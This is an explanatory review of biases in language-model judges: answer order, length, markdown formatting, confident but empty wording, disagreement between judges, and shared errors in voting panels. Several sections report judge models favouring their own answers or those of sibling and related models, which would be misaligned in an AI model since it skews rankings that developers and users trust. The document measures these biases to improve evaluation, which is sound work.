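Answer order affects most judges' verdicts more when the questions are hard. Across 17 judges, the average share of verdicts that reversed when the answers were swapped rose from 9.9 percent on MT-Bench to 17.3 percent on JudgeBench, where one answer contains an error. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 12.7 to 38.0 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7 to 25.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed only about 2 percent of their verdicts on JudgeBench because they usually found the error.

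*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls position bias negligible in the five judges it tested in spring 2025, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it measured the bias with pairs of identical answers. Such a test can miss position bias. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 always called identical answers a tie, though they were badly biased when answers were merely similar. Soumik's results on real MT-Bench answers are less reassuring, since counting inconsistent verdicts as ties raised the share of ties from 3 to 14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4 to 21 percent for GPT-4o.

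The direction of the bias can change with the task. When GPT-4o-mini compared text summaries in *BayesJudge*, it gave inconsistent verdicts on 329 pairs when their order was swapped, and on 273 of those it chose the second summary both times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini judged which of two school texts was easier to understand, and 97 percent of its inconsistent verdicts favoured the text that came first. On student essays, only 3 percent did. A correction measured on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

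### What swapping leaves behind

The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and to call a tie when the verdicts conflict. If the judge's bias toward the first answer is stronger than a slight preference for one of the answers, this method records that preference as a tie.

A small extension of the Bradley-Terry model shows how much this can hide. It appears in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* by Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), among others. Let d be the strength of the judge's preference for system X over system Y, and k the pull of the first position. Then

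P(X wins when first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + k))

P(X wins when second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − k))

Suppose d = 0.4 and k = 1.5. Without any order effect, X would win 60 percent of comparisons. With the order effect, X wins 87 percent when shown first and 25 percent when shown second. Counting every conflict as a tie gives X a win rate of 56 percent, the average of the two, which is 6 points above an even result instead of 10.

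The evaluator can recover the original lead by estimating k together with the strengths of the systems. In this example, the log-odds are about 1.9 for 87 percent and −1.1 for 25 percent, and their average of 0.4 corresponds to the original 60 percent. *DIAL* (2026) uses a ranking model with such an order term, then adjusts the result to a limited number of human comparisons. The estimate works because the judge compares the same pair in both orders, but it assumes that the pull is equally strong for all pairs. Estimating k separately for each type of question is safer, since the pull on GPT-5.4-mini changed direction between tasks.

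Brocai and Becker argue that the hidden preferences rarely matter for a ranking. A reversal is a real error when one text is far better, but when two texts are almost equally good, either verdict fits the Bradley-Terry model, so a reversal does little harm to the ranking. They tested this on 200 school texts that teachers had compared and 200 student essays with human grades. On the school texts, the small model Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in both orders only 22 percent of the time, but its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent 78 percent of the time, and its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

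Across all 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the accuracy of the ranking correlated much more strongly with consistency on the most unequal pairs (0.90) than with consistency on the closest pairs (0.25). This is encouraging for anyone ranking texts of very different quality, but it helps less when a developer compares two versions of one model, because nearly all those pairs are close. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as leading systems become more alike.

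Swapping can also make a judge look worse than it is. On 200 LLMBar pairs, Soumik found that swapping lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73 to 62 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 84 to 76 percent. Every LLMBar pair has one right answer, so when the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree and are recorded as a tie, the tie counts as a mistake. A judge that is right in only one order therefore gets no credit, whereas a single call would give it half credit on average. Soumik advises against swapping on such tests, but averaging the accuracy from both orders would avoid the penalty and still show each answer equally often in each position.

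### Repetition and extra detail

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original. An answer about how cells use genetic information, for example, described transcription and translation twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

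GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed in 91 percent of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 failed in 9 percent, or two cases. In the genetics example, GPT-3.5's output described the repetition as a more comprehensive explanation. The test measures whether a judge detects plain repetition, but a longer answer from a real system usually contains more detail, which may or may not be useful.

AlpacaEval offered a more realistic test because its judge had compared more than 120 models with the same baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) used a single sentence in the prompt to ask several models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information. A preview version of GPT-4, which was also the baseline, won 64.3 percent of comparisons with its own normal answers when asked for detail and 22.9 percent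 when asked to be concise.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts for model m and baseline b on each question x:

P(m wins) = logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(L / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. The first term is the difference in quality between the two models. In the second, L is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of L, and φ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The last term allows for questions that suit one model better than the other. Removing the second term and averaging the resulting probabilities over all questions gives the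 length-controlled win rate.

As an invented example, suppose a model has a quality difference of −0.5 and a length effect of φ = 0.8, and the last term is zero for the question. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61. The total is then 0.11, so the model wins 53 percent of the time. Without the length term, the total is −0.5 and the model wins 38 percent of the time. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the win rate with the length term would be only 57 percent.

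The table shows what the correction did to three real models under the different instructions.

| Model | Concise: uncorrected | Concise: length-controlled | Normal: uncorrected | Normal: length-controlled | Detailed: uncorrected | Detailed: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
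| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The correction also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters compared with the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places. A Mistral-based model from the company Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98, but that comparison covered only 38 models, and chance could explain the increase (p = 0.07).

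Instructions about length still affected scores after the correction. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 12 points higher when told to be detailed than when told to be concise. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 percent depending on its target length. Some of this may be leftover bias, but a very short answer can leave out something useful, and the judge should penalize that. Researchers have also shown that judged benchmarks can reward answers with no useful content.

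The regression also needs both long and short answers from every model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the data don't show how it performs at equal length, so the corrected win rate is only an extrapolation from the regression formula. The paper suggests that this may have distorted the result of one of its own models, whose answers had grown by about 1,900 characters.

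### Separating length from quality

Xu and colleagues show a more general problem: a judge's verdicts cannot separate its bias toward elaborate answers from the quality of those answers. Suppose that every answer has its own quality and that the judge adds a fixed bonus to every elaborate answer. If the bonus were smaller and every elaborate answer were better by the same amount, the predicted probability for every comparison would be the same, so no number of comparisons can show which description is right. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where even 26 times as many comparisons did not help.

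AlpacaEval's regression gives a definite answer because it describes the quality of all of a model's answers with only a few numbers. If the model wins more often on questions where it writes more, the regression mostly attributes this to length. This is reasonable if the model pads its answers at random, but if it writes more when it has more relevant content to include, the correction removes some of the credit it deserves.

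Xu and colleagues tested their own correction, which assumes that quality and presentation are unrelated. It helped on LLMBar, where the more attractive answer is often worse, but made results worse on SummEval and Nectar, where the assumption fails. A more reliable method is to show the judge the same content at two lengths. Any preference between the versions then directly measures the bonus for length, as long as the extra words add nothing.

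### Why two studies of length bias disagree

Norman and colleagues report that length bias has almost vanished. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict did not reach 0.011 for any of their 21 judges. Soumik used 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one shorter and one longer, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would score +1.

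Both studies tested the five judges in the table, so the choice of judge can't explain the disagreement. The last column gives Soumik's scores for formatting, on the same scale.

| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for longer answers (Soumik) | Preference for formatted answers (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
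| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The raw correlation between length and verdicts in a set of answers can reflect both a judge's bias and real differences in quality. If the longer answers are better, an unbiased judge will produce a positive correlation. If they are worse, a judge biased toward length may produce a correlation near zero, because its bias and the difference in quality cancel out, so a low correlation is weak evidence that a judge is unbiased.

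The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation about 0.02 away from zero, but all 21 judges' correlations are closer to zero than that, and 17 are below 0.005. This would happen if, for example, the calculation combined both orders of each pair without reversing the sign of the length difference, because consistent verdicts would then cancel out. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one prompt, with reasoning switched off where possible, and don't claim that the problem is solved in general.

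Soumik's pairs come closer to isolating length, but there are only 50 of them, so each score is uncertain by up to 0.28 in either direction. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro show clear preferences. Claude's −0.12 could easily be chance, although Soumik interprets it as a preference for concise answers. The pairs are also imperfect, because 16 of the 50 answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to expand came out shorter. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the text counted as longer was the original, which had no filler.

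Judges also discount obvious padding more readily than detail that sounds informative. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer with added elaboration to an equally good one without it, but penalized obvious padding. The penalty fits the repeated-list test, in which a good judge noticed the redundancy.

Soumik also tested whether judges recognize useful length by cutting 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of their original length. The judges preferred the complete version in 88 to 100 percent of cases, which was correct because the shortened answers lacked some of the content. A judge that ignored everything related to length would miss this difference.

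Both studies could be partly right if length mainly acts as a tie-breaker. Length would then have little effect on pairs with an obvious winner, which are common in MT-Bench, and a large effect on pairs with identical content. Neither study tested this directly, but if it is true, length matters most when two systems are similar in quality.

### Headings, bullet points and bold text

Chat models often write in markdown, a notation that displays as headings, bullet points and bold text. For the last column of the table, Soumik gave the judges 50 pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, in both orders. Four of the five judges clearly favored markdown. A score of +0.76 would mean that a judge chose markdown 88 percent of the time, if it never called a tie.

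The preference for markdown also varied by subject. On math questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version every time. On creative writing, Gemini's preference for markdown was much weaker (+0.25), Claude showed no preference, and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Some of the preference for markdown may be justified, because headings can make a technical explanation easier to follow but rarely improve a story.

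Soumik and one other person therefore chose between the versions on 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 percent of the time, while the four judge models chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. With only 60 human choices, the 57 percent has a margin of error of at least 13 points, so the gap is convincing for the most biased judges but not for the least biased one. The two people agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs, which suggests that the formatting made little difference to them.

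### Soumik's nine prompting methods

Soumik also compared nine ways of running a judge, from a plain prompt to combinations of several models. Some methods asked the judge for step-by-step reasoning, scores on five criteria or a comparison with a reference. Others combined several calls to the judge. The table shows how often the verdicts matched human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs, including ties. The combined method asks for reasoning and scores on the five criteria, and runs each comparison in both orders.

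| Judge | Plain prompt | Swapped order | Reasoning first | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result, at about a fifteenth of the cost of Claude with the same method. The combined method clearly helped both models, but the evidence that it helped Llama is weaker. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, although a study of this size could miss an improvement of less than 4 or 5 points.

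Part of the gain is probably unrelated to length or formatting. Humans labeled 24 percent of the pairs as ties, but Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled only 4 percent as ties with the plain prompt. The combined method raised this to 16 percent by counting inconsistent verdicts as ties, so more of those verdicts could match the human labels. Claude, by contrast, already labeled 24 percent as ties with the plain prompt, but evidently often chose the wrong pairs. When it reasoned before giving a verdict, its ties fell to 4 percent and its other verdicts became more useful.

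The combined method agreed most with human raters but did not remove the preference for markdown. Claude's markdown preference score rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. Reasoning alone lowered the scores further, to 0.49 and 0.60. The combined method also raised GPT-4o's preference for longer answers from −0.04 to +0.28. Better agreement with people therefore does not prove that a judge has become less biased. The human raters may have liked detailed answers too, or the gains elsewhere may have outweighed the bias.

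Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. The first option was not among the nine methods tested, and the 2023 results on answer order give reason to doubt the second. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding other features, such as the presence of lists, to their regression, but the result would again depend on an assumption about how those features relate to quality.

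Converting every answer to plain text removes the advantage of decorative formatting. It also removes useful formatting, such as a table comparing prices, and users will see the formatted answer. An evaluator can judge the answers both with and without formatting. If a system leads only in the formatted version, its lead depends on presentation, and the evaluator has to decide whether that presentation helps users.

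### When style outweighs substance

Choosing a wrong answer because it sounds better is a more serious error than preferring one of two equally good answers. Xu and colleagues tested judges for the more serious error, using sets of 30 answers assembled from true and false statements. Exactly five answers in each set contained only true statements. The researchers added empty, authoritative-sounding phrases to some answers, regardless of accuracy, and then had judges compare the answers in pairs.

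With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, only half of the five correct answers ended up in the top five on average. With Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, 64 percent did. Additional comparisons didn't help, because the judges made the same kind of mistake each time. Correcting for elaboration raised the results to 82 and 86 percent. The correction worked here because the researchers had made accuracy and elaboration independent, which an evaluator can't assume about answers from real systems.

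The correction made no difference for the strongest judges, whose rankings were not distorted by elaboration. Applying it to an unbiased judge can also do harm. In a simulation of such a judge, it lowered the share of correct answers in the top five from 86 to 79 percent. An evaluator should therefore first test whether the judge has the bias. A few answers with trusted quality labels can be enough for this test.

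Surface features can also bias single-answer grading. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10 before and after changes that left the content intact, such as adding a few explanatory phrases or putting the label "GPT-2" in front of the text. Negative cues lowered scores more than positive ones raised them. In open models, each type of cue shifted the judge's internal activity in a characteristic direction. Adding that shift biased the scores of unaltered answers, and subtracting it moved biased scores back towards their original level. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't normally provide for commercial judges such as GPT-4.1.

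## What changes when another model is the judge

Judge models differ in which errors they detect and in how strongly the order, length and formatting of answers influence them, so different judges can give the same answers different scores. An MT-Bench score of 7.9 therefore depends on the judge as well as the system, and means little unless the judge is named.

### Two judges for Arena-Hard

In 2024, LMSYS scored a group of systems on Arena-Hard twice, once with a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and once with Claude 3 Opus. The prompts and the baseline model stayed the same.

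| System | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 78.0 | 76.3 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 71.8 | +11.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 63.6 | +16.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5 | 56.1 | +14.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 37.9 | 30.6 | −7.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8 | 34.7 | +9.9 |
| Yi-34B | 23.1 | 46.6 | +23.5 |
| Starling-7B | 23.0 | 45.0 | +22.0 |

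The June 2023 version of GPT-4 led the open model Yi-34B by almost 15 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but trailed it by 16 when Claude was the judge. The published margins of error were about 3 points at most, so chance can't explain the reversal.

LMSYS read some of the cases where Claude and GPT-4 Turbo disagreed and found that Claude rarely rated one answer much better than another. Claude sometimes missed small errors in code and math, or identified them but treated them as minor, while GPT-4 Turbo penalized them heavily. The two models also applied different criteria. On a coding question, for example, Claude might prefer the most educational solution and GPT-4 Turbo the most practical one.

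A lenient judge pulls all scores towards 50, which would help weak systems such as Yi and Starling. Leniency can't explain why Claude 3 Opus moved further above 50, or why the two smaller Claude models rose from below 50 to above it. Favouritism could explain those gains, but not the even larger gains of Yi and Starling, which are unrelated to Claude. Every score also depends on how the judge rates the baseline, an early GPT-4. If Claude rated the baseline's answers lower than GPT-4 Turbo did, most other systems would gain, whoever made them.

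LMSYS preferred GPT-4 Turbo as the judge because its ranking was closer to the Chatbot Arena voters' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.77 for Claude.

### Self-preference and answer quality

Zheng and colleagues had already looked for self-preference in 2023. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25 percent more. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the models preferred their own answers. They also saw no easy way to run a controlled experiment, because rewriting an answer in another model's style may change its quality.

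A strong model should often rate its own answers above those of other models, because they are often better. A high win rate for its own answers is evidence of bias only if a measure independent of the judge shows how good the answers are. Researchers have since tried several ways to get such a measure.

One way to check whether a judge unfairly favours its own answers is to use human ratings. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores judges gave their own answers with those they gave other models' answers, after accounting for independent human ratings. Some judges, though not all, favoured themselves and models from the same family. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used trusted reference judgments in a similar way. Qwen2.5-72B rated its own answers highly, but the reference judgments suggested that they really were better.

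Another method uses questions with known answers. A judge that can't solve a question will often vote for a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. If that answer is its own, the vote looks like self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared how often judges voted for their own wrong answers with how often they voted for another model's. After this correction, 51 percent of the apparent cases of self-preference were still statistically significant.

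### Twenty judges and pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on answers of roughly equal quality. The models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

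Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. The researchers recorded how often it chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline:

self-preference = (share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer twice) − (share of pairs by other models where it picks a designated answer twice)

| Judge | Picked its own answer twice | Baseline | Self-preference |
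|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Assuming that every judge inflates its own score would therefore be wrong for about half of them.

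A value near zero doesn't show that a judge is fair, because the judge may have hardly any consistent preferences to measure. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, almost never picked the same answer in both orders. A separate test for this problem required a judge to pick the better answer in at least 80 percent of very unequal pairs.

The baseline also fails to correct for a judge's general taste, such as a liking for long answers, though the researchers intended it to. By their definition, each pair of other models' answers counts twice, once with each answer designated. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its taste. This fits the published baselines, which are all below 50 percent. So if a judge likes long answers and also writes them, the method counts this as self-preference. That may be the right result for someone who wants to know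 whether a judge will help its own system, but it doesn't show that the judge recognizes its own writing.

The definition of equal quality is also unreliable. On about half of the individual answers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by more than 0.25 points, which exceeds the margin for counting two answers as equal. Three people sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups matched the machine's labels for 79.8 percent of pairs. These cases were chosen to be hard, but some of the measured self-preference could still come from real differences in quality that the two outside judges missed.

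Studies have not settled whether stronger models are fairer judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) notes that earlier studies typically found more self-preference in larger, more capable models. *Beyond the Surface* found less of it in larger models after accounting for answer quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that more capable models were often no less biased, or even more biased. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies compare different models, and a newer model from another company differs in much more than size. But they do mean that a strong judge may still favour its own answers.

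Yang, Hu and colleagues also tried to reduce self-preference by having the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of the five choices decided the verdict. This lowered self-preference by 31.5 percent on average, so most of it remained.

### Related models

A judge model can be biased even when none of the answers it compares are its own. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher", and the student may pick up the teacher's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favoured student models when the judge was related to the teacher, for example because both came from the same family. This bias is harder to detect than ordinary self-preference because the student can have a different name and developer from the judge. If a team trains one of two systems on GPT answers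 and then uses a GPT model as the judge, it should check the result with an unrelated judge.

Judges can also disagree for reasons unrelated to who wrote the answer. Garg (*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, 2026) compared judges trained to have different characters. The judges gave different scores to the same stories, but only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family.

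### Five judges and nine systems

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (November 2026), Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim had five current models judge the same 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems to test whether changing the judge would change the ranking.

Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, prompt and analysis before collecting the main results. This makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They made one significant change, dropping a planned sixth judge after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They disclosed the change and said the sixth judge would have required another hosting account.

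The 4,000 comparisons cover 33 pairs of systems, with about 120 votes per pair. The votes clearly favoured one system in 23 of these pairs. The table shows how many clear conclusions each judge reached on those 23 pairs and how many matched the voters'. It also gives each judge's kappa (agreement with single votes, corrected for chance) and Kendall's tau (agreement with the voters' ranking of the nine systems).

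| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Conclusions that matched the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

An evaluator who used Flash-Lite or Haiku as the judge would have got nearly the same ranking as thousands of human votes produced. With Luna, their conclusions would have been right no more often than chance. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, while Opus and Sonnet could reason a little, so the result may reflect this setting more than the model. But many evaluators switch reasoning off to save money, and they could not have detected the problem from Luna's verdicts alone.

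Collecting more verdicts would not have made the weaker judges match the voters. Han and Kim drew samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons to see how many each judge needed to reproduce the voters' preference reliably. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 on 22 of 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. Sonnet failed on six pairs at every sample size, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. On these pairs, the judge either preferred the other system or showed almost no preference.

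### Preferences for a provider's systems

None of the five judges had written any of the answers, but most of the nine systems came from the same three companies as the judges. Han and Kim measured how much higher or lower each judge scored a company's systems than the voters did, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0. Opus scored Anthropic's systems 0.10 higher than the voters did, and Sonnet scored them 0.07 higher. Both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. Flash-Lite scored Google's systems 0.16 higher than the voters did.

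A bias toward the judge's own provider could explain this result, but not the others. Haiku, an Anthropic model, lowered the scores of Anthropic's systems by 0.10. Luna, an OpenAI model, raised them by 0.25, more than any Anthropic judge did.

Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google may not be a bias. Haiku's scores differed from the voters' in almost the same way, with gains for Google and OpenAI and losses for Anthropic. Voters had ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and the three Claude systems last. If Haiku and Flash-Lite shared the voters' taste but applied it more consistently than individual voters did, they would give the top systems even higher win rates and the bottom systems even lower ones. Flash-Lite would then seem to favour Google only because Google had a popular system. This doesn't explain the scores from Opus and Sonnet, which raised systems that the voters had ranked low.

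The Arena team published an analysis with twelve judges on 30 September 2026. Unlike Han and Kim's study, it included comparisons in which the judge had written one of the answers. According to Han and Kim's summary of the analysis, most judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models, and the judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voter.

### A second judge from another company

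A common way to check a result without human votes is to repeat the evaluation with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, the three cheapest judges, and accepted a conclusion only if the results from two of them supported it.

Requiring two judges to agree raised the average share of conclusions that matched the voters' from 80 to 90 percent. All of the improvement came from rejecting Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they got wrong, so combining them didn't improve accuracy. When Haiku and Luna had to agree, only eight conclusions remained, and seven were right.

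Checking Luna's conclusions with Haiku was very useful, because it removed six of the seven wrong ones. Checking Haiku's conclusions with Luna was harmful, because it discarded 15 correct conclusions and kept the only wrong one. An evaluator without human votes can't tell which of these situations applies. Frequent disagreement between the judges is a sign that at least one of them disagrees with the human voters, but it doesn't show which one.

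Agreement between models is also generally weak evidence that they are correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that models can agree because they share a bias, a memorized rule of thumb or a preference for a position in the prompt.

Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter in 15.8 percent of the comparisons where none of them declared a tie. If their disagreements with voters had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5 percent. This doesn't prove that they shared real mistakes, because each comparison had only one vote, and three perfect judges would all disagree with a voter who clicked on the worse answer.

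The results for whole systems are more reliable because careless votes largely average out over 120 comparisons, but these results still measure only what visitors liked.

### Four judges that agreed

Changing the judge model made very little difference in *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026). In this test, 23 systems answered 74 questions from Brazilian exams for entering the judiciary, including exercises that require a complete court judgment. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored every answer from 0 to 10.

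The two judges whose rankings of the 23 systems differed most had a tau of 0.897, which means they ordered about 240 of the 253 pairs of systems the same way. Leaving out any one judge moved no system by more than two places.

Two differences from Han and Kim's study can explain this. The judges in *Magis-Bench* received the exam board's official marking scheme for each question, which listed what a good answer had to contain and the points for each element. Chatbot Arena's prompts have no marking scheme, so each judge had to choose its own criteria. *Magis-Bench* also covers a wide range of systems, with average scores from 1.82 to 6.97, and judges can easily agree on the order of systems so far apart. The nine systems in Han and Kim's study were all strong models from 2025.

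The two studies also measure different things. Pires and colleagues compared judge models with each other, whereas Han and Kim compared judge models with people. No legal expert checked the scores in *Magis-Bench*, and the researchers acknowledge that their judges could all reward formal language or miss the same legal error. The researchers did show that the judges can recognize an answer that satisfies the marking scheme. When GPT-5.2 wrote answers with access to the scheme, the judges gave them an average of 9.96.

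The choice of judge still affected the order near the top of the ranking. GPT-5.1 ranked itself third, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. The other three judges ranked Claude third and GPT-5.1 fourth or fifth.

The paper's check for self-preference can miss it when a judge is strict. The check compares the score a judge gives itself with the average score it gets from the other three judges. GPT-5.1 scored itself 0.22 points lower than the other judges did, but it scored the other four systems in the top five about 0.70 points lower. Relative to those systems, it rated itself about half a point higher than the other judges did. That gap may be due to chance or a defensible difference of opinion, but a check for self-preference should still account for how strict each judge is.

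### Three judges and a majority vote

When judges disagree, one solution is to let several of them vote. Whether the majority is more accurate than one judge depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

Suppose three judges each pick the better of two answers 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are. If p is the accuracy of one judge, this happens with probability

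p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The panel is right in 89.6 percent of comparisons, almost 10 points more than a single judge.

Now suppose that in 10 percent of comparisons the worse answer has an attractive feature, such as confident wording, that misleads all three judges. In the other 90 percent, each judge is right eight times out of nine, independently of the others, so each judge's overall accuracy is still 80 percent. For that 90 percent, the formula with p = 8/9 gives a panel accuracy of 96.6 percent. The panel gets all the misleading comparisons wrong, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 96.6 = 86.9 percent.

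| Errors | One judge | Majority of three | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 89.6% | almost 100% |
| Half of them shared by all judges | 80% | 86.9% | 90% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the judges share some of their errors, using three still improves accuracy, but no number of judges can raise it above 90 percent. The judges will also all agree on the comparisons that mislead them, so those wrong verdicts will look especially reliable.

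A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single judge if the judges differ in skill. If one judge is right 90 percent of the time and two others are each right 65 percent of the time, the majority is right 83 percent of the time, even when their errors are independent. This happens because the two weaker judges overrule the better one more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Shared errors in real panels

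Judge models share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide how two sentences are related, for example whether one contradicts the other. Each item has a reference label, so the results don't depend on one person's taste. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, less than one such item would be expected.

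The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. In about half of the errors on those 51 items, the judges reported a contradiction where the label did not, so they seem to share a specific bias. Some labels may also be wrong, which would make accurate judges appear to share errors. Sorting sentence pairs differs from comparing chat answers, so the exact number may not apply to MT-Bench.

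Asking the same model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang asked Qwen3-1.7B for repeated verdicts on LLMBar, the test of whether a judge notices broken instructions. Its accuracy was 46.3 percent with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. The correlation between errors was above 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and around 0.7 for the MiniMax models. Under the formula the paper uses, three judges that are each 80 percent accurate, with errors correlated at 0.7, reach only 80.5 percent together. Panels of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict, perhaps partly because all the judges used the same prompt.

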